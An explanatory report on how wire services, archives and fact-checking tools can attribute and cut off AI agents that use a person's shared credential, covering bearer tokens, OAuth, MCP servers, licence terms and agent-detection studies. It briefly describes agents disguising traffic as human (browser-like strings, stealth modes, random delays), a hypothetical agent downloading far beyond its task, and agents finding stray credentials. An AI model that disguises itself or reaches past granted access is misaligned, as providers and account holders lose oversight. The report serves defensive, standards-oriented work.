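# Identifying AI agents to third-party services when they act with a person's credential

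## What a service sees when an agent uses a person's key

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Many of those actions take place on other companies' systems, such as searching a news archive, pulling stories from a wire service or looking up a claim in a fact-checking database. The companies that run these services (the providers) usually require a credential, which is a password, key, token or anything else that a caller presents to gain access. Often the agent has no credential of its own and uses one that the provider issued to a person. The provider then has no direct way to tell whether a person or a program chose the request. If the program misbehaves, revoking the credential also cuts off the person's access.

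A hypothetical regional newspaper has twelve reporters and three subscriptions. One is to a wire service, which has issued the newspaper a single API key, a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request. All twelve reporters share that key. They use their staff accounts to sign in to a licensed archive of old newspapers, and each has a personal key for a fact-checking tool. The reporter who covers planning gives a research agent the wire key and asks it to find everything written about a housing developer since 2015. The agent starts downloading thousands of wire stories an hour, most of them unrelated to the developer. The wire service wants to stop the downloads without cutting off a paying newsroom three hours before its print deadline.

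### One request, step by step

The planning reporter typed a goal. The agent's program passed that goal to a language model, along with a list of the tools available. The model returned text that called for a search with certain terms. The program turned the text into a web request, added the key and sent it. Only the result of that last step reaches the wire service, and it looks roughly like this:

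```
GET /v1/stories?q=housing&from=2015-01-01&page=212 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.wire.example
Authorization: Bearer nk-4e1c97
User-Agent: python-requests/2.32
```

The top line holds the query, which is for page 212 of the stories since 2015 that match "housing". The lines below it are headers, short labelled fields sent with the request. One contains the key, and another describes the program that sent the request (here, a common programming library). The provider also learns the time and the network address at the other end of the connection.

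Each of these is weaker evidence than it looks. The key represents all twelve people at the newspaper. The address may not single out one person either. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that defines web requests, notes that organisations often group their requests behind a common intermediary, so a whole newsroom can share one address. If the agent runs in the cloud, the address belongs to a data centre, which is a hint, but plenty of ordinary business software runs in data centres too.

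The sender writes the User-Agent header and can put anything in it. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues published API specifications, found 71 providers whose specifications declare the header, usually as a requirement. The site objects that providers now use "a string the agent chose" to decide whether an agent may read their content.

The name of that header can mislead. In web standards, a "user agent" is any program that starts a request, and the IETF's examples include light bulbs and bathroom scales as well as browsers. The IETF explicitly states that the term does not imply a human user at the other end when the request goes out. HTTP is also stateless, so each request can be understood in isolation. A server must not assume that two requests on one connection come from the same program, unless the connection is secured and specific to that program. The service therefore links Tuesday's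 thousands of downloads mainly by the key, which also groups them with the other eleven reporters' searches.

The service never receives the sports reporter's instruction, the model's output, or any sign of whether the reporter was at the keyboard. If the reporter also has a script that fetches football results every Saturday, its requests would carry the same key as the agent's, probably the same address, and quite possibly the same User-Agent line. A person decided once what the script would fetch, whereas the agent decides as it goes along, but the service can't see this difference directly because it arises entirely before a request is sent. The speed and order of the requests may suggest that an agent sent them, but they don't prove it.

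### The parties

Five parties are involved in the download, and the one that most wants to know what is happening is in a poor position to find out.

| Party | In the example | What it can know about the downloads | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The planning reporter | The goal, though perhaps not the individual requests | The agent |
| Customer | The newspaper, which holds the accounts and licences | Whatever its own network and sign-on logs record | Staff accounts |
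| Agent platform | The company or system that runs the agent | Every request, and the step that led to it | That agent, or one running copy of it |
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The text going in and out of the model, if it hosts the model | The platform's access to its hosted model |
| Provider | The wire service | Key, address, headers, query | The key |

The same company may develop the model and run the agent. If the reporter instead runs the agent on a laptop with a freely downloadable model, the laptop is the agent platform and the model developer sees nothing.

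None of this makes the agent an intruder. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency in users' accounts, describes agents as "account-level proxies" that act within the account holder's permission. It says the dispute is over whether someone who may perform an action by hand may also delegate it to a machine. At the newspaper, the person who gave permission was not the account holder. The planning reporter agreed to let the agent use the wire key, but the newspaper may never have heard about it, and the wire service had not.

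### What the key establishes

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who an entity is, from authorization, which determines what it may do. When the wire service receives the key, it does both in one lookup. It finds the newspaper's account and sees that the subscription covers, for example, text stories but not photographs. Both checks correctly succeed for the agent's requests, because the key is genuine and the subscription covers the stories.

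Attribution means working out which person or program was behind a particular request. The shared key authenticates the newspaper but doesn't show which person or program within it was behind the request. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions, in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for transparent attribution of actions and a clear line between "human intent and agent execution".

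The key is a bearer credential, so a service can't tell from the key alone whether the reporter, the agent or a thief is using it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in exactly the same ways, without proving anything further. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password. An authorization server issues the program a credential called an access token. API keys and passwords are also bearer credentials, and so usually are session cookies, the strings a browser sends to stay signed in.

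*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways party A can act for party B. Under impersonation, A has B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B" there. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and the recipient understands that A is acting as B's representative.

In the impersonation that Jones and colleagues describe, an authorization server issues A a credential that identifies B, and it can limit that credential to certain rights, a short period or a single use. Pasting a key into an agent's settings has the same effect on the recipient, but without those limits and without anybody at the provider agreeing to it. Because the wire key belongs to the whole newsroom, an agent using it impersonates the newspaper rather than the planning reporter. The agent would pass for the reporter only if it used the personal key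 for the fact-checking tool.

An agent can also impersonate a person without a key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, notes that agents often impersonate users in ways opaque to outside services, such as through screen scraping and browser use. An agent that controls the planning reporter's browser, already signed in to the archive, sends the reporter's session cookie and the browser's usual headers. The paper proposes explicit delegation instead, with a token that identifies both the user and the agent.

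### What NIST wrote in August 2026

On 27 August 2026, NIST published *Back to the Future*, a post critical of the ways people currently give agents access. According to the post, individuals handing their personal and work credentials to agents has "quickly become a common pattern". The post gives no figures, but it draws on conversations with industry and on public comments about a February concept paper, which received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). This is decent evidence that practitioners often see the practice, but it doesn't show what share of people do it.

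NIST objects to credential sharing because it breaks accountability, and with it non-repudiation, the ability to show afterwards that a certain party performed an action and cannot credibly deny it. If the newspaper's lawyers asked the wire service on Wednesday who had downloaded all those stories, the honest answer would be that the newspaper had.

According to the post, static API keys "do not prove identity", and any person or service that gets hold of one can call the API. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The newspaper's wire key is now in the agent's settings, and each copy is another place it can leak from. NIST adds that API keys give broad access with no finer limits. That seems a little strong as a general rule, since a provider can attach limits to a key in its own records, but it fits the wire key well enough.

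NIST's passage on telling agents from humans is the closest to the wire service's problem. An enterprise can register the agents it deploys internally and give them identities. In consumer-facing settings, NIST writes, enterprises have little or no control over the agent's identity and "may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human", especially where users share their credentials. The wire service sells to a business, but it faces the same difficulty because the agent belongs to someone else.

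NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. Pasting the key at the newspaper took ten seconds, and NIST concedes that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is the easy one.

NIST's project will help the newspaper sooner than the wire service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), aims to let access systems distinguish agent identities from human ones. But it concentrates on enterprises that control their own agents, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort. Separate guidelines that NIST (2026) finalised in September are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, but the planning reporter's agent is not an attacker and has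 the key because its user provided it.

### Signatures and signed tokens

A provider that wants better evidence than a copied string usually turns to public-key signatures. The signer generates a private key *sk*, which stays secret, and a linked public key *pk*, which anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone made *s* from that exact message with the matching private key. With a sound scheme, there is no known practical way to derive the private key from the public key.

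A private key never has to be sent, whereas the reporter's software must send the wire key to use it, so every system that handles the request could copy the wire key. A signature establishes only that something with access to *sk* signed *m*. To connect the signature to a name, the provider needs a reason to link the public key to somebody. The newspaper may have registered the public key in advance, or the sender may have a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a party the provider trusts, that this public key belongs to that name. Someone could also replay a signed message, since a copy with its signature will still verify tomorrow. To guard against this, signers include the time or a one-time number in what they sign, along with the details of the request.

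Signed tokens put the same mathematics to work on credentials. The usual format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which in its signed form has three parts, as the documentation from Authlib, a software library, sets out: a header that describes the token type and the algorithm, a payload of claims, and the signature. The IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT)* standardises the names of the common claims. If the newspaper's sign-on system issues JWTs, the one that the planning reporter's browser presents to the archive might contain these claims (with the time written out for legibility):

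```
iss (issuer):      login.newspaper.example
sub (subject):     reporter-07
aud (audience):    archive.example
exp (expiry):      Tuesday, 17:30
```

The archive reads the issuer's name and verifies the signature with the public key it already holds for the newspaper's sign-on system. It then checks that the token names the archive as its audience and has not expired. It can do all this without contacting the newspaper. The signature protects the claims from alteration, but anyone who obtains the token can read them unless the issuer also encrypts it.

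The newspaper's sign-on system signed the token once, when it issued it. The signature shows that the token is genuine, but not who is presenting it. A signed token can therefore be a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it. The sample token in Jones and colleagues' standard is a bearer credential in the form of a JWT that is valid for one minute.

With proof of possession, the issuer ties the token to a public key, and the sender must sign something new with the matching private key each time it uses the token. Someone who steals only the token cannot use it. NIST recommends one such scheme, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), against token theft. The method is less helpful for telling an agent from the person it acts for. If the private key is on the planning reporter's laptop and the agent runs there under the reporter's account, the agent may well be able to sign too,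 and the archive will receive valid proof that the right key was used. For the archive to tell them apart, the agent needs a key that the reporter does not use, and it must be unable to use the reporter's key.

A token can be an unguessable reference that doesn't contain its claims, as Jones and Hardt describe, and the provider may then have to ask the issuer what it stands for. This can require an extra exchange, but the issuer can change its answer at any time, whereas a provider that only checks a signature and an expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires. Under their standard, a program that presents a revoked token should get an "invalid token" error and may then request a new token and try again, so revoking a token achieves little if the underlying permission remains.

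### Attributing the request and withdrawing the access

On Tuesday afternoon, the wire service needs to find out whether it can attribute the downloads to the agent, and whether it can withdraw the agent's access while the planning reporter keeps working. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, similarly distinguishes establishing who acts on whose behalf from limiting the authority that passes to the agent. The newspaper's subscriptions show that a service can do one without the other.

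Suppose the planning reporter notices what is happening and calls the wire service to admit responsibility. The service now has about the best attribution it could get, but it can still revoke only the one key, which twelve people depend on. It could refuse every request with the agent's User-Agent line, but that would work only until an update changed the line, and it might well block the football script too. It could issue the newspaper a new key, but then somebody would have to get it to twelve reporters before deadline and keep it out of the agent's settings.

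Suppose the fact-checking tool lets reporters create a second key, and the planning reporter has made one, labelled it "misc" and given it to the agent. The reporter also uses it occasionally in a spreadsheet. One day thousands of lookups arrive under "misc" and the provider revokes the key. The agent stops, and the reporter keeps working with the original key. The provider was able to stop the lookups without learning whether software or a person chose any of them. This works only if the agent cannot reach the original key. NIST warns that agents may find and use stray credentials, and a key in a file on the same laptop would be easy to find. In fact, each reporter has only one personal key, so revoking it would leave the planning reporter without the tool, though the other eleven could still use it.

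Both answers improve if the agent has its own relationship with the provider. *AI Identity* describes the Triangle of Trust, a model in which user and agent, agent and service, and user and service must each establish trust separately, so that an agent cannot gain access on the user's standing alone. At the newspaper, the relationship between agent and service is missing, so the wire service can neither attribute the downloads to an agent nor cut off that agent separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers VERA, a system that revokes single links in a network of delegations and preserves access to a shared agent as long as another independent path of authorization remains valid. This requires separate links, but the wire service sees only one, which everybody shares.

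How much a provider should care about attribution depends on what it wants to use it for. After an IETF meeting with many proposals for identifying agents, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why we want to identify them and what that means for the people they act for. If the wire service is worried only about the load on its servers, it doesn't need to know what chose the requests, as long as it can stop them. But if the archive's licence covers only human readers, an agent that reads forty articles a day at a reporter's pace may breach it every day without giving the archive a reason to investigate.

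## How wire services, archives and fact-checking tools grant access now

Wire services were selling automated access to news long before AI agents existed. Thomson Reuters' *Reuters Content Delivery Platform* (2018) describes a website for people and several ways for programs to get stories. A newsroom's software could poll a news feed with an authentication key. An application could keep checking for new stories and save them to a folder on the newsroom's servers. Software could also use a login and password to request data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Unattended overnight requests were normal, so a wire service can't conclude from automation alone that something is wrong.

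Reuters has since moved customers to a newer API. BLOX Digital, whose software brings wire stories into publishers' systems, wrote a guide to the change with Reuters. Reuters planned to retire the older API at the end of 2025. The old credentials don't work on the new one, so customers have to ask Reuters for a client ID and a client secret, which are in effect a username and password for a program.

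That credential identifies a connection rather than a person. This helps a little if a newspaper's publishing system has its own client ID, because Reuters can refuse that ID without affecting the reporters' website logins. If the newspaper uses one ID for everything, the ID works like a shared key, and Reuters can't refuse one use without refusing them all. BLOX Digital doesn't say whether a customer can have several IDs, and Reuters shows its reference material only to people who log in with Reuters credentials.

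### Reuters' route for AI software

In 2026 Reuters launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that agents use to call outside tools and data sources. An MCP server offers operations such as searching for stories or fetching a photograph. The AI application calls an operation when the model outputs a request for it.

Patricia León Elías, a senior product marketing manager at Reuters News Agency, described the server in a sponsored article. A customer's AI platform can query text, photos and video in natural language, and setup takes days, whereas an API integration took months. Five customers tried it before the launch, and one connected it to a newsroom research tool in about a day. Licensing controls apply automatically, so the AI system gets only content the customer already subscribes to.

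Those limits depend on the customer's subscription. León Elías doesn't mention what credential the AI platform presents or whether Reuters can tell apart two agents at the same newspaper.

A product that Reuters announced in September gives a better idea of who is involved in a request. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Reuters links CuttingRoom to its MCP server for newsroom AI video editing* that the server now connects to ShortCut, an AI assistant from the video-editing company CuttingRoom. An editor asks for footage in plain language, and ShortCut finds it, places it next to the newsroom's own material and can make the cuts. Each customer connects its own Reuters account, so Reuters can know which customer is asking, and it may well know that the request came through CuttingRoom. The announcement doesn't cover whether Reuters also learns which editor typed the request. According to Abu-Fadel,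 it also doesn't explain how editors can review the assistant's individual decisions.

A separate route for AI helps show which requests come from AI, even when they aren't labeled. People rarely write MCP requests by hand, so a request to the MCP server probably came from an AI application. If Reuters controls MCP access separately from website access, it could turn off a newspaper's MCP access and leave its website access on. That would stop a runaway agent and let the newsroom keep working, but it would also stop every other agent at the newspaper.

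A request through the MCP server doesn't show who chose the query, because an AI application may be passing on a person's search word for word. The server also identifies only the agents whose users have connected them to it. An agent that controls an editor's browser can still use the ordinary website, where it looks like the editor.

*Trusted Financial Data for AI*, from the financial data company LSEG, describes another MCP server that carries Reuters news. LSEG's server also applies each customer's permissions. A bank that subscribes to both servers could lose access to one and still use the other. In July 2026, LSEG published a list of supported AI clients. The list shows which assistants should work, but not whether LSEG verifies which assistant is calling.

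### AFP and the Associated Press

The developer julesbonnard offers *afpnews-mcp-server*, an MCP server for Agence France-Presse (AFP), but does not say whether AFP endorses it. The server can run in two ways, and AFP's position is different in each.

In the simpler version, the server runs on the user's computer. The user puts an AFP account's API key, username and password into a settings file, and an assistant such as Claude Desktop starts the server when it needs news. If the account is a reporter's, AFP sees the requests as the reporter's, and julesbonnard describes nothing that would let AFP know an assistant is involved.

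In the other version, an organisation runs one server for many people. The server has a single API key, and each user signs in with their own AFP credentials, so AFP can tell which server sent a request and which user it was for. Disabling the key stops the agents of everybody who uses that server, while disabling a user's account stops both the agent and the user. To stop only one reporter's agent, AFP would have to refuse requests that combine that reporter's account with the server's key. This is possible in principle, but julesbonnard doesn't describe any such rule.

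A newspaper that runs the shared server can also find out which AI application is connected, while AFP may have to ask. When a user signs in, the server has to send them back to the application they came from, and it accepts only approved return addresses. The published list includes addresses for Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat, and the server always accepts programs on the user's own machine. The user signs in at the MCP server, which issues its own tokens to the application, and Julesbonnard doesn't mention passing the application's name on to AFP.

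The same server includes a ready-made prompt for verifying claims against AFP's fact-checks, which uses the same account as the news search. If AFP suspended that account because an agent sent too many fact-check lookups, the reporter would also lose access to the news wire.

The Associated Press (AP) does worse, at least through the *Associated Press Media API MCP Server*, which the developer rbonestell labels unofficial. The server has no user sign-in and needs only a single AP API key, which the user puts in an environment variable, a setting the operating system passes to a program at startup. The instructions for Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and ChatGPT's desktop application all have the same line for the key.

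That one key serves 26 tools. Some search for stories or download them in full. Others read the account's download history and quotas, or create and delete "monitors", which send alerts about news topics. So an agent that only needs to look up old stories can also delete the newsroom's earthquake alert, if the account's plan includes monitors. A search-only key would reduce this risk, but rbonestell describes no such key.

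The number of requests in AP's logs is a poor guide to what the agent did. One call to the server's bulk search can collect up to 2,000 results, and because a page holds at most 100, collecting all 2,000 would take at least 20 requests to AP. The server also keeps search results for three minutes by default, so if the agent repeats a search within that time, AP may not receive a second request.

By default, rbonestell's server requests only AP content in the customer's plan, which protects the customer from unexpected charges, but the user can turn this off by changing one setting. A limit in the customer's own software is good protection against an agent's mistakes, but almost none against a user who wants to remove it. According to León Elías, Reuters applies its licensing controls itself. AP does enforce its own rate limits, which vary by plan, and lets customers retrieve their download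 history for the past 365 days. A newsroom could use that history to work out what its agent took, as long as nobody else was downloading on the same account.

### Registering the program or signing in the user

Some providers already require more than a copied key. TT, the Swedish news agency, has customers register a program with its sign-on system before the program can get an access token. The token carries scopes, which are named limits on what it allows. If the program needs a person to log in, TT has to set up the registration by hand.

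A newspaper could register its publishing system and its research agent separately, and TT would see a different client identifier (the name an authorization server uses for a program) for each. TT could then refuse the agent's identifier without affecting the newspaper's other access. This depends on the newspaper registering the agent honestly. If a reporter copies the publishing system's credentials, or one of its bearer tokens, into an agent, TT sees the publishing system's identifier.

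Scalekit, a company that connects agents to outside services, documents a connection to the MCP server run by MT Newswires, a financial news wire. Each user signs in to MT Newswires once through OAuth, and Scalekit stores and renews the resulting tokens. The agent never handles the tokens, so it can't leak them into a log or use them elsewhere.

An agent's developer can use Scalekit's registration with MT Newswires or create its own. Under Scalekit's registration, agents from unrelated companies could all arrive with the same client identifier, so refusing it would stop all of them. If a developer has its own registration, MT Newswires can refuse that developer's agents without affecting anyone else's. In both cases, MT Newswires may also be able to withdraw one user's token without disabling that user's website login, which is close to what a provider wants. Scalekit doesn't describe how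 MT Newswires would withdraw the token.

CourtListener, an archive of US court records run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, shows why a provider that supports OAuth may also keep simpler credentials. Free Law Project's *Machine to Machine (M2M) Access with API Tokens* explains that its MCP server accepts OAuth for interactive applications such as Claude and ChatGPT, and API tokens for software that can't open a browser to sign in. An application that uses OAuth gets a short-lived access token and a refresh token for obtaining the next one. Each refresh token works only once, which is awkward for a service that runs many copies of a program, because one copy's renewal invalidates the refresh token that the others hold.

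As a result, agents with a person nearby get short-lived credentials, while agents that run alone get the simpler kind. This is backwards for security, since nobody is watching the agents that run alone. One advantage for Free Law Project is that withdrawing an agent's API token shouldn't affect the user's website password.

Many library archives, including JSTOR and ProQuest, can admit a whole institution by its network address. A student on the campus network, or an agent on the student's laptop, can then read articles without a personal credential. If an archive blocked the address to stop the agent, it would also cut off the rest of the university.

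Google's Fact Check Tools API, which searches fact-checks from many publishers, takes an API key that belongs to a software project. A developer can create several keys in a project and delete each one separately. The developer can therefore easily give an agent its own key, but Google can't tell from a key whether it was created for an agent.

### The access paths compared

The table shows what each credential identifies and how precisely a provider could cut off access. The last column is inferred from how the credentials work, because there is little public documentation on cutting off agents. "Not stated" means the documentation doesn't specify, and a provider may well do more than it publishes.

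| Access path | Credential | What it identifies | Several per customer? | Agent traffic marked? | Smallest thing the provider could switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters' newer API | Client ID and secret | A connection | Not stated | Not stated | One client ID |
| Reuters' MCP server | Customer's Reuters account; exact form not stated | The customer | Not stated | Only by the route | Perhaps one customer's MCP access |
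| AFP, server on the user's computer | API key, username and password | An AFP account | Not stated | No marker described | The key or the account |
| AFP, shared server | One API key, plus each user's sign-in | The server and the user | One sign-in per user; keys not stated | No marker described | The whole server or one user |
| AP, unofficial server | API key | An AP account | Not stated | No marker described | The key |
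| TT | OAuth access token | A registered program | Programs register separately; limit not stated | Only by the program's registration | One program |
| MT Newswires, through Scalekit | OAuth access token | A user and a registered application | One sign-in per user | Only by the application's registration | Perhaps one user's token |
| CourtListener's MCP server | OAuth access token or API token | Not stated for API tokens; the user for OAuth | Not stated | Only by the route | Perhaps one token |
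| Google's Fact Check Tools API | API key | A software project | Yes | No marker described | One key |

Providers would like to know the customer, the user and the particular agent, but none of these access methods clearly reveals all three. MT Newswires comes closest because its tokens can identify a user and an application, but two copies of the same agent working for the same user might still look identical.

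The AP server's single key is closer to normal practice than TT's registered programs, at least in published code. The security company Astrix examined about 5,200 open-source MCP servers for its *State of MCP Server Security 2025* and found that 53% relied on static secrets such as API keys, while 8.5% used OAuth.

Those figures count programs, so a server that nobody installed is weighted the same as one with thousands of users. They also don't measure whether keys are shared. A static key can belong to a single agent, and the provider can then revoke it without cutting off anything else. The study does show that most of this software had not adopted OAuth. If a program's only setting is a field for a key, many people will paste in one they already have.

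### What the licences allow

A provider's contract may forbid the use of agents even if the provider can't recognise them. These contracts differ a lot in what they forbid, and an agent can breach one without anyone sharing a password.

Thomson Reuters' general terms for US customers (2023) prohibited sharing passwords. Without written permission, customers also could not automatically download data or connect it to other software, "whether through APIs or otherwise". They could not use the company's material to train AI, or let third parties use it. Thomson Reuters updated its general terms in September or October 2026, depending on the country, and news agency customers may have separate contracts. The 2023 text therefore shows how such a contract works but is not a guide to what a Reuters customer may do today.

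Suppose a reporter had given an agent a password under those terms. If the agent ran on a cloud platform, another company would have received the password, which looks like sharing. If it ran on the reporter's laptop with a downloaded model, no other company would have received it, and the reporter could argue that they hadn't shared it. But the clause on automatic downloads and connections would have applied to both agents, and to a ten-line script, because it didn't distinguish scripts from agents.

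Under terms like these, whether an agent may access content depends on written permission. A customer that connects to an MCP server at the provider's invitation presumably has that permission, but presumably lacks it when the same agent uses an editor's password to fetch the same story through the website. The provider has less information about the request in the second case, where the contract is more likely to forbid it.

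Euromoney's *News Subscription Standard Terms* (2026), for customers in the Americas, restrict how subscribers use the articles. Subscribers may not train AI models on the content or enter any of it into an "external Artificial Intelligence tool". A person who reads an article normally and pastes two paragraphs into an outside chatbot breaks this rule. Euromoney has nothing to detect, because no agent has visited the site and no one has shared a credential.

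It is unclear whether Euromoney's terms allow an agent that runs entirely inside the subscriber's own systems. The ban on entering content into an AI tool covers only external tools. The next sentence bars subscribers from sharing the content, and counts putting it into "an Artificial Intelligence tool" as sharing, without the word "external". An in-house agent is allowed only if this second rule is also limited to external tools. The broader reading would forbid it, but would leave "external" in the first rule with no clear purpose. A newsroom that wants to rely on the narrow reading would be wise to ask Euromoney first.

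The standard data licence in LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Data Terms*, which cover its risk data and not the Nexis news archive, doesn't allow "automated or machine usage" or use in connection with AI. A customer that wants either must have it written into the order form. Under these terms, an authorised user may share content with other authorised users of the same material but can't extend that permission to an agent, because agent use has to be agreed between the customer and the provider.

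Some contracts are also written as if every user were a person. Insurance Insider, a trade publication, gives each authorised user a unique username and password, which they may not share, and expects to hold their name and work email address. A newsroom could invent a name and a mailbox for its agent and pay for another seat. The publisher could then close the agent's login without affecting anyone else's, but it would have a false name on file and wouldn't know that the user was software.

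Insurance Insider also reserves the right, in some circumstances, to restrict a subscriber's access or ask the subscriber to moderate its usage. Asking may be the most practical option in the contract when the provider can't identify an agent, because the subscription keeps running while the newsroom works out whose agent it was.

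## Detecting an agent that does not identify itself

A provider needs some reason to think a newsroom is using an agent before it can ask the newsroom about it. The agent's requests could carry a label, but many agents have no published policy of using one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented default for disclosing to users or third parties that they are AI.

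Their list began with 95 candidates, which they found by running research queries through language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings and handle varied tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and the public had to be able to use it without engineering skills. The 30 that qualified at the end of 2025 were 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. The list would not include an agent that a newspaper's own developer wrote last month, though a wire service may well receive requests from it.

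Seven of the 30 agents published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges, so a website could check one against the other. Six used browser-like strings and home or local IP addresses, which made their traffic resemble a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Staufer and colleagues read public material and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may identify themselves accurately in a way that nobody documented. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

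The count of one signing agent is already out of date. By April 2026, Google had an agent that declares its name and sends requests from published addresses, and the company was experimenting with signatures, according to TollBit (2026). Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but few carried a signature at the end of that month (Rijo, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, 2026). In November, Rijo reported that sites can now act on one account behind a shared agent by using a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for a user (*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026).

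That is close to what the wire service wants, but it depends on the agent platform's cooperation. An agent on the planning reporter's laptop that sends `python-requests/2.32` in its User-Agent header is as anonymous as it was in 2025. Unless a law or contract requires someone to disclose the agent, the provider has to infer its presence.

### What a website can measure

At least in controlled experiments, websites can distinguish human visitors from legitimate agents and scrapers to some extent. However, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer as saying that website operators "can no longer distinguish" between them.

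In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test websites behind various anti-bot defences. They recorded 1,383 visits by six agents, older automation tools and the researchers themselves. They then trained a classifier to identify what had made each visit, using one kind of evidence at a time.

The declared software name is the easiest evidence to collect and to fake. A website can check it by running a script in the page that reads the browser's version. Fayolle and colleagues used this check to find one tool that declared an older version than it was running. But an agent that works inside the reporter's own copy of Chrome declares that copy's real version, so the check finds nothing wrong.

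A network address can show whether a visit came from a data centre or a home connection, and commercial lists record which addresses have a history of abuse. Using only addresses and network names, the classifier identified the right tool 60% of the time. Agents running on the researchers' own machines shared an address, while two cloud services each spread their visits over more than thirty networks. One of Cloudflare's free bot defences let even crude scrapers through, probably because they came from a university network with a good reputation.

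Connection fingerprints come from the first message of an encrypted connection, in which a program lists the encryption methods and options it supports. The message varies with the software, and a tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code. This code identified ChatGPT Agent every time, but overall accuracy was 45%. Agents that ran in an ordinary browser often produced the same code as a person using that browser.

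A browser fingerprint adds details that a script in the page can read, such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other visitor in the study had. Browser fingerprints alone gave 93% accuracy, and all the evidence together gave 99%.

Browser fingerprints mostly describe the machine. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents through 1,000 trials each and asked 56 students to do the same tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Three of the agents shared browser fingerprints with one another. No student shared one with an agent, but the students used their own computers, which may explain the difference. If an agent takes over a person's own browser, the fingerprint may not change.

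Behaviour on the page is better evidence than a browser fingerprint because it depends on who or what is operating the browser. The agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the page. The students also typed more slowly and less evenly. Wang and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score that falls with missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 only when there are none. Detection based on browser fingerprints scored 0.82, and detection based on behaviour scored 0.999.

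When the classifier used behaviour alone, it scored much lower on tasks it had not been trained on, between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints brought the score back above 0.93. An archive that bought a detector trained on shopping sites would therefore want to test it on its own search page first. It would also have to allow the detector about a minute of activity, because the combined score levelled off only after that.

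Any provider can use request timing, because it needs no script in the page. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three ordinary crawlers. Over whole sessions, timing alone identified the visitor with 86% accuracy. But the F1 score for recognising people was 0.54, the lowest of any group, which is a problem for a provider that most wants to avoid blocking people. After only the first few requests, the average score across all groups was about 0.3.

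### How far to trust the scores

The best detection results come from small, controlled experiments. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, six script configurations and three agent configurations. None of its four classifiers mistook a person for software, but they were tested on only 24 human visits, made by four people. Even if those visits were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate *p* of up to about 12%, since the chance of no errors in 24 visits, (1 − *p*)²⁴, would still be about 5%. The evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes because the same four people made repeat visits.

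To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them use one of the researchers' own laptops. A classifier using connection data seemed to recognise people, with an F1 of 0.97, but it may largely have recognised the laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal the machine, the score fell to 0.84. A classifier using behavioural data still identified every visitor correctly.

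Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, trained a classifier to identify which of 14 language models was controlling a browser, using only its actions and their timing. The classifier reached an F1 of up to 96% when every model ran inside the same agent software, but did little better than chance when it was trained on one agent program and tested on another. The study did not compare agents with people, but it suggests that a detector may need new training data whenever a developer updates the software around the model.

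| Study | Visitors compared | Strongest result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents, older tools, the researchers | 99% accuracy with all evidence | 45% with connection fingerprints alone |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, 56 students | F1 of 0.999 from behaviour | 0.63 on one unfamiliar task |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, 30 people, three crawlers | 100% accuracy from behaviour | F1 of 0.54 for people from timing |
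| Xu and Li | Three agents, six script configurations, 12 people | No errors from one classifier | Another called 47 of 360 script visits agents |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, no people | F1 of up to 96% | Near chance in different agent software |

Someone who wants to hide an agent can disguise where its traffic comes from, alter what its browser reports or vary its pace, but this doesn't always work. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, "stealth" modes often made agents easier to detect because the altered details contradicted one another. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays badly weakened their classifier, but it largely recovered once they retrained it on delayed traffic. To retrain its own classifier, a provider would first have to notice the change and collect new examples.

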